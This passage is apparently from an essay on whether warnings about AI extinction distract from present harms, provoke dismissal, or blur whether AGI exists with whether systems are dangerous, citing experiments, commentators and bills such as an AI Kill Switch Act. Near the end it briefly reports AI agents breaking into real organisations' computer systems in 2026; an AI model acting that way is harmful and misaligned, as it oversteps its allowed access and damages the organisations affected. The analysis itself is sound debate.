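In May, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In June, the rating rose by 0.11 points instead. Based on the June figures, the true change was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so any distraction in that experiment was small.

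In every group, people also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. This is good evidence against the simple idea that reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs.

The experiments are weaker evidence about public debate as a whole. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has heard warnings for years. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, but an editor has limited space on the front page and must choose which stories to put there. The experiments also took place two years before the warnings of 2026.

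#### Newspapers, voters and lawmakers

Hoes and Gilardi cite Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often matches existential-risk themes. Public opinion in surveys is more mixed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews earlier polls and finds that Americans were consistently more concerned than excited about AI. They worried about lost jobs as well as existential threats, and where polls offered the option, many said they were equally concerned and excited.

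Distraction may be a bigger problem for institutions than for individuals. The review of anthropomorphism cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide documented social, economic and environmental harms. According to the review, the experiments don't show how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Two proposals in Congress may be examples of doomsday framings distracting from present problems. According to Mint, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down dangerous systems, and Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Showing that such bills are a distraction would require evidence that bills on privacy or discrimination lost time or votes because of them. The Kill Switch Act is also a poor example because Lieu defends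 it by pointing to a breach that has already happened.

### Do warnings provoke blanket dismissal?

In his January essay, Amodei criticised "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about AI. He blamed a backlash against AI safety partly on people who used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without enough evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, rejects this as a "false narrative" and says Amodei uses the word "quasi-religious" to lower the status of people who are more worried than he is.

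Price quotes a 2023 Washington Post article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and cited critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". But this does not show that doomsday language caused the critics to dismiss the claims. They might have rejected the same claims in plainer language because they thought the evidence was poor.

The experiments are some evidence against a general backlash. On average, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. But a minority may have reacted the other way, and a newspaper headline is milder than a prophecy, so Amodei could still be right about some readers and some language.

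Political leaders who rejected Amodei's proposal in September gave other reasons. According to Romero, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. These are objections to slowing down. A government could fully accept the warnings about danger and still refuse to slow down for fear that a rival would not.

Estimates of the chance of doom may also encourage fatalism. A figure such as 10% can make the future seem a matter of chance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A forecaster can account for those choices when estimating a probability, but readers who see only the number in a headline can't tell which choices the forecaster assumed.

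### Existence, nearness and danger

Doomsday framing makes it easy to confuse whether AGI exists, whether it is near, and whether today's systems are dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) moves from OpenAI's definition of AGI to Astra's release, safety fears and the Hugging Face breach within a few lines. A reader could easily conclude that AI has become dangerous because AGI has arrived.

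The fears in the article do not depend on whether Astra is AGI. The article quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

Each matter needs its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
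|---|---|
| Does AGI exist? | Broad tests of a current system against a stated definition |
| Is AGI near? | Trends in what AI can do, and forecasts by people with good records |
| Are current systems dangerous? | Investigations of incidents, and tests of what systems can do when safeguards fail |

People can hold almost any combination of views on whether AGI exists or is possible, how near it is, and what to do about the risks of AI. Hassabis thinks that AGI does not exist yet but is near, and that safety work has to speed up now. Someone who agreed with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible could still want strict rules for AI agents that can break into computers.

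In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations while experts were still arguing about whether any machine was AGI. The break-ins harmed those organisations whether or not the agents were AGI.

Danger is also poor evidence that a system is general. Swoboda and colleagues describe an AI system that scientists designed to find new medicines. In 2022, researchers showed that it could also propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known ones. The system could not plan a journey or draft a contract. A regulator deciding who may use it would need to know how easily someone could make the chemicals, not whether the system was AGI.
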